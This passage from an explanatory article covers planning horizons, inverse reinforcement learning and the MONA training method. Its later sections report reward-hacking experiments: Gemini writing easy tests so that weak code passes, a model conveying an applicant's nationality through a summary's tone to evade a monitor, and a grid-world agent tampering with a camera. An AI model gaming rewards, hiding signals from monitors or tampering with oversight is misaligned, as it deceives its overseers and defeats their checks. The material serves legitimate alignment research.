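R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, and |Π_γ̂| is the number of policies that are optimal for some candidate reward at the discount factor γ̂. The square-root term bounds the error from having few examples. It grows with γ̂ because a longer horizon makes more policies possible, which makes it easier for the observer to overfit. The other term bounds the loss from using the wrong discount factor and shrinks to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀.

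Xu and colleagues count only one possible policy at a discount factor of 0, which is correct only if, in each state, the same action has the highest immediate reward under every candidate reward function. Without this restriction, any policy could be optimal at a discount factor of 0 under a reward function that rewards its actions, and a shorter horizon wouldn't reduce the number of possible policies.

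The bound is also too loose to help choose a horizon. With 100 states, 100 examples, a true discount factor of 0.99 and 90% confidence, it allows a loss of more than 99% of the largest possible loss, even if we choose the best γ̂ and count only a single policy.

The experiments give better evidence. They used four kinds of grid world with a true discount factor of 0.99, and two standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning. The error was the number of states in which the inferred policy chose a different action from the demonstrator. In every task, and with every amount of data, the discount factor with the lowest error was below 0.99. Observers could also find a good discount factor without knowing the demonstrator's full policy, by inferring the reward from 80% of the examples and testing it on the rest.

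As the amount of data grew, the best discount factor fell from a high value and then rose again, although the bound suggests it would only rise. Xu and colleagues explain that when examples are very scarce, a long horizon helps the observer guess what the demonstrator would do in nearby states.

These results concern imitation, and an inferred reward can predict an agent's behavior well without capturing its goal. For example, an observer who assumes depth 1 and watches an agent that always goes right could infer a reward for each step to the right. That reward predicts every move in this corridor, but if someone swapped the two exits, an agent following it would go to the exit worth 1. The case for a shorter horizon is therefore strongest when the observer will use the inferred reward in the same environment.

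### What stays hidden when the planner is known

An observer who knows exactly how an agent plans and has seen all its behaviour may still not know its reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for agents that are optimal except for a controlled amount of randomness. Given one starting distribution and one set of transition probabilities, the observer can identify the reward only up to potential-based shaping and changes to the rewards of actions the agent never takes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions that the ambiguity disappears if the observer knows a policy whose expected reward is 0 in every state.

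Shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, so for an optimal agent the ambiguity it creates is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the problem can be more serious under other forms of discounting, where an agent's behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information about its reward to identify the policy that would be best for it.

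For example, suppose a present-biased corridor agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and also multiplies every reward that isn't immediate by 0.15. It takes the left exit from cell 1 and goes right from every other cell, whether the right exit is worth 1.6 or 10. But the best choice in cell 1 is to take the left exit if the right exit is worth 1.6, and to go right if it is worth 10. Even an assistant that knew the agent's exact bias couldn't tell from its behaviour which way to send it from cell 1.

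As with the depth-3 planner, a different task would help. In a corridor with only five cells, the agent in cell 1 would need five moves to leave on the right. If the right exit were worth 10, the agent would value leaving there at 0.98, slightly less than the 1 it could get immediately. In a four-cell corridor, that value rises to 1.09, and the agent goes right. If the right exit were worth 1.6 instead, the agent would still leave on the left. An observer who can choose the tasks can therefore learn much more than one who watches the same task repeatedly.

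### Inferring planning depth from people in traffic

The planners so far have a single horizon or a budget that doesn't depend on the situation. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let planning depth vary with what is happening around a person. They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Their method learns one reward and several policies with different planning depths, then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

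The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched what people did in episodes that it hadn't seen:

| Model | Street crossing | Highway driving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method with an unlimited horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One depth for everything | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation without a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

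Letting planning depth vary within an episode improved the predictions, although direct imitation predicted actions better still. The inferred rewards correlated with those of the standard method at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving, so the improvement didn't come from finding very different goals. Rewards from repeated runs of the same method correlated only slightly better, at 0.80 to 0.88.

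The inferred depth is also hard to interpret as the number of steps a person looks ahead. Each policy uses an estimate of the value beyond its depth as a leaf evaluation, so a policy with a short depth can still account for distant consequences. On the highway task, the measured change in depth near other vehicles was only weakly reproducible across training runs.

Kim and colleagues checked their findings against questionnaires. More impulsive drivers increased their planning depth more near other vehicles, with a correlation of 0.42 after adjusting for task scores. Among pedestrians, the correlation was −0.25 and could have been due to chance. People whose depth varied less were more anxious, but this link was no longer clear after the same adjustment.

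One proposed test of the method is to put people under time pressure. This should shorten their planning without changing what they want, so a method that separates planning depth from reward should infer a lower depth and the same reward.

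## Why shorten a learner's horizon on purpose?

Designers sometimes choose a short horizon even when a longer one is feasible. A planner with a poor model can make better choices if it ignores distant predictions, and a short horizon makes a learner with a faulty reward less likely to learn elaborate ways of exploiting that reward.

### When the model comes from little data

Suppose cell 1 of the corridor offers a third action, a jump that lands in cell 7 one time in 20 and otherwise ends the task with no reward. The jump is worth 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. But an agent that has tried it once and landed in cell 7 estimates its value at 9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent jumps instead of walking right, which is worth 5.314. With a discount factor of 0, it takes the left exit and gets 1. That is far from optimal, but it's more than twice what the jump is worth. After 100 tries, the estimate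 would be close to 0.45, and the agent with the longer horizon would do better.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain this effect by counting the policies that could be optimal when the rewards are fixed but the transition probabilities are unknown. With a discount factor of 0, there is only one such policy if each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward. Raising the discount factor never removes a policy from the set. With S states and A actions, a high enough discount factor allows at least A^(S−2) policies, unless the best immediate reward is the same in every state. For ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

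A planner picks the policy that looks best in its model. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them looks best only because the model is wrong. Statisticians call this overfitting. If the planner has n samples of every action in every state, uses a discount factor of γ, and is judged by a higher factor γ_eval, its loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

$$\frac{\gamma_{eval}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{eval})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2SA\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

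R_max is again the largest possible reward, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal. As in Xu and colleagues' bound for inferred rewards, a higher γ reduces the loss from short-sightedness but increases the loss from errors due to limited data.

The count holds only if immediate rewards distinguish the actions, and often they don't. In cells 2 to 6 of the original corridor, both moves give a reward of 0, so at a discount factor of 0 the planner has no basis for choosing among 32 policies. Adding a bonus of 2 for each rightward move leaves only the correct policy. A short horizon therefore protects against a bad model only if the rewards within it distinguish the actions.

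### The best horizon grows with the data

To test the prediction, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. For each problem, they simulated agents that recorded 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions. They built a model from each set of records, planned with 11 discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and measured how well each plan did in the real problem.

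The best discount factor rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every problem. But its average never exceeded 0.65, far below the true discount factor of 0.99. The bound predicts the direction of this effect but not its size. Even with 50 runs, which give about 25 samples of each action in each state, the bound is lowest at a discount factor of 0.

The same is true of planning depth. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a game-search method, on RockSample, a benchmark with episodes of hundreds of steps. UCT had an accurate simulator but could simulate only a limited number of futures before each move. At all three limits tested (5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulations), an intermediate depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the limit.

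A designer can choose the discount factor by cross-validation, planning with a model built from part of the data and evaluating the plan in a model built from the rest. In 10,000 random problems, cross-validation performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor at each amount of data, while no single factor did well at all of them. The evaluation can be biased when data are scarce, because a model built from few samples makes the environment look more predictable than it is.

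### Discounting as a penalty on large values

Many learners never build a model. Temporal-difference learning, for example, moves the value estimate for each state towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that lowering the discount factor in this method from γ_eval to γ has the same effect as keeping γ_eval and adding a penalty of

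$$\frac{\gamma_{eval}-\gamma}{2\gamma}\,\hat V(s)^2$$

for each visited state s, where V̂(s) is its estimated value. The equivalence also requires multiplying the rewards by γ_eval/γ and the learning rate by γ/γ_eval. Lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.9 gives the penalty a weight of 0.05, and lowering it to 0.5 gives a weight of 0.49. Statisticians use similar penalties, known as regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise.

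The equivalence also reveals a weakness. The penalty applies only when the learner visits a state, so it least affects rarely visited states, where the estimates are likely to be worst. Amit and colleagues confirmed in random four-by-four grid worlds that a lower discount factor helps less when the data cover the states unevenly. It helps more when the recorded agent moves slowly between parts of the environment, because a small sample then represents the whole environment poorly. In these grid worlds, an ordinary penalty on the learner's parameters worked about as well as a lower discount factor.

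Results in simulated robot control varied by task. With 200,000 steps of experience, discount factors around 0.99 worked best, but with less experience, lower factors generally did better. The ordinary penalty sometimes helped more than a lower discount factor and sometimes less. Amit and colleagues recommend testing several discount factors for each task.

*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) estimates how much a model's error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where the model is more reliable. *HaM-World* (2026) kept a learned model fixed and changed only the planning depth. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual depth of 6. Model error may not be the only cause, since a fixed number of sampled plans also covers long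 sequences less thoroughly.

### When the reward is faulty

With enough data, the statistical reason for a short horizon disappears, but the safety reason remains because more data can't correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward for something its designer doesn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step hacks from multi-step hacks, which require at least two steps, neither sufficient alone. Multi-step hacks are harder to detect because each step can look harmless, and an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

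MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The learner tries to maximise only the reward for its next action, and an overseer adds approval for actions that seem likely to be useful later:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\,\big[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big].$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to predict an action's consequences rather than wait to observe them. Like TAMER, the method trains a depth-1 learner and relies on someone else to look ahead. The approval acts as a kind of reward shaping.

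In the corridor, a perfect overseer could set the approval for each move to 0.9 times the optimal value of the cell it leads to. As with ideal shaping, a depth-1 learner then chooses correctly in every cell. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy whenever the approval is ideal in this sense. If the overseer instead predicts how well an imperfect expert would do after each action, the learner does at least as well as that expert.

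An ordinary learner can misuse the same approval because it adds up rewards over time. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving back and forth between cells 6 and 7 forever is worth about 85, compared with 10 for leaving. The step back is worthwhile only because of the approval that follows it, which MONA does not count toward the value of that step.

Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about incentives. An ordinary learner can gain by choosing actions that influence any later state or reward, whereas a MONA learner can gain only by influencing the immediate result and reward and the current approval. The MONA learner therefore has no incentive to prepare a hack that yields reward later, even one the overseer would never have noticed.

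### Three experiments with faulty rewards

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. Both methods used the same rewards, so the main difference was whether rewards for later steps affected the training of earlier ones.

In the first task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests that poor code could pass. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to a higher training reward, but MONA led to code that did better on separate, more thorough tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the task doesn't show how often a model without that instruction would learn to write easy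 tests.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A rewarded decision scored 1 point and any other scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The model trained with MONA averaged about that. The ordinarily trained model scored higher by conveying nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

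The monitor's penalty for any mention of nationality probably didn't cause the hidden signalling. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still conveyed nationality indirectly. They suggest that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

Both of these tasks have only two steps. The third, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world with episodes of up to 50 steps. The agent should push one box into a hole, but it can collect a second reward if it first tampers with the camera that watches the hole. With accurate approval, a one-step learner behaved as intended, and longer horizons made tampering more common. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without tampering. When the hack required more steps, the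 agent could also plan further ahead before finding it.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the results for neural network agents from data that the original researchers had released. He also trained agents with approval from a learned model instead of a perfect overseer. The last row of the table shows his best result:

| Training method | Tampered | Behaved as intended |
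|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the published contrast, but Heath didn't repeat the training behind them, so they aren't an independent replication. The third row comes from a single configuration trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Learned approval didn't teach the task in that time. Heath points out that agents that seldom complete the task also have little opportunity to exploit it, so his result is little evidence of whether learned approval would prevent tampering after longer training.

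### How the overseer forms its approval

MONA's protection depends on the approval reflecting what the overseer expects to happen, not what happens. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The hidden signalling returned, because the learner could raise its approval by writing summaries whose tone swayed the copy.

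The paper describes a range of ways to form approval. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task alone, which rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out. A more permissive overseer asks whether the action would help if the agent finished the task. This is often easier, since people can judge many plans they couldn't devise.

An overseer could also consult a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market. But traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, without telling the overseer why. In the extreme case, the overseer watches the whole episode and passes the later rewards back to the earlier actions, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect safety to decline as approval depends more on outcomes, but they leave it to others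 to measure how quickly.

### What MONA gives up

A MONA learner won't generally learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. In its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that experts thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer with the experts' judgement would have discouraged it. In a game with clear rules, that would only weaken the program's play. When the reward may be faulty, discouraging such moves can also prevent harm, because an overseer often can't tell a brilliant move from a harmful one.

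MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming task, the model could still cheat when writing the code, without preparing for it when writing the tests. It could also try to mislead the overseer about its current action, since the theorem does not rule out that incentive. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, which might be a severe limit for very capable systems.

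Designers can compromise by training on a few steps of reward and adding approval at the end, although a slightly longer horizon can bring less reward, as it did in the corridor. A learner with a horizon of a few steps can also find a hack that takes more steps than that, if the preparation happens to bring reward early.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They thought better monitoring was enough for most purposes, but expected monitoring to become less reliable as systems grew more capable.

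### A short objective doesn't prevent planning

A system trained with MONA can still take distant consequences into account, unlike a fixed-horizon planner, because MONA shortens the horizon of the training objective, not of the system's reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with language models, which learn to predict one piece of text at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs.

MONA may even encourage a system to represent distant consequences, because working out where an action leads helps it predict what a far-sighted overseer will approve of. A network trained on perfect approval in the corridor could learn to compute the value of the whole route to the right exit. It would then have information about the exit five moves away, unlike a depth-1 planner with the original rewards.

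The incentive theorem therefore describes what training reinforces, not the system's abilities or goals. A model might already have long-term goals from earlier training, or develop a way of pursuing them that its overseer happens to approve of. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue hacks that MONA never rewarded. They also cite an essay by Richard Ngo, who doubts the value of short-sighted training because a system may learn to optimise for the future on its own.

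To test whether MONA can remove a bad habit as well as avoid creating one, the researchers started training in Camera Dropbox with a network that always tampered with the camera. In all three runs, MONA taught it the intended behaviour. This shows that the method can correct a habit that lowers the learner's approval. But a model that planned far ahead and behaved well during training for its own reasons would already receive high approval, so MONA would have nothing to correct.
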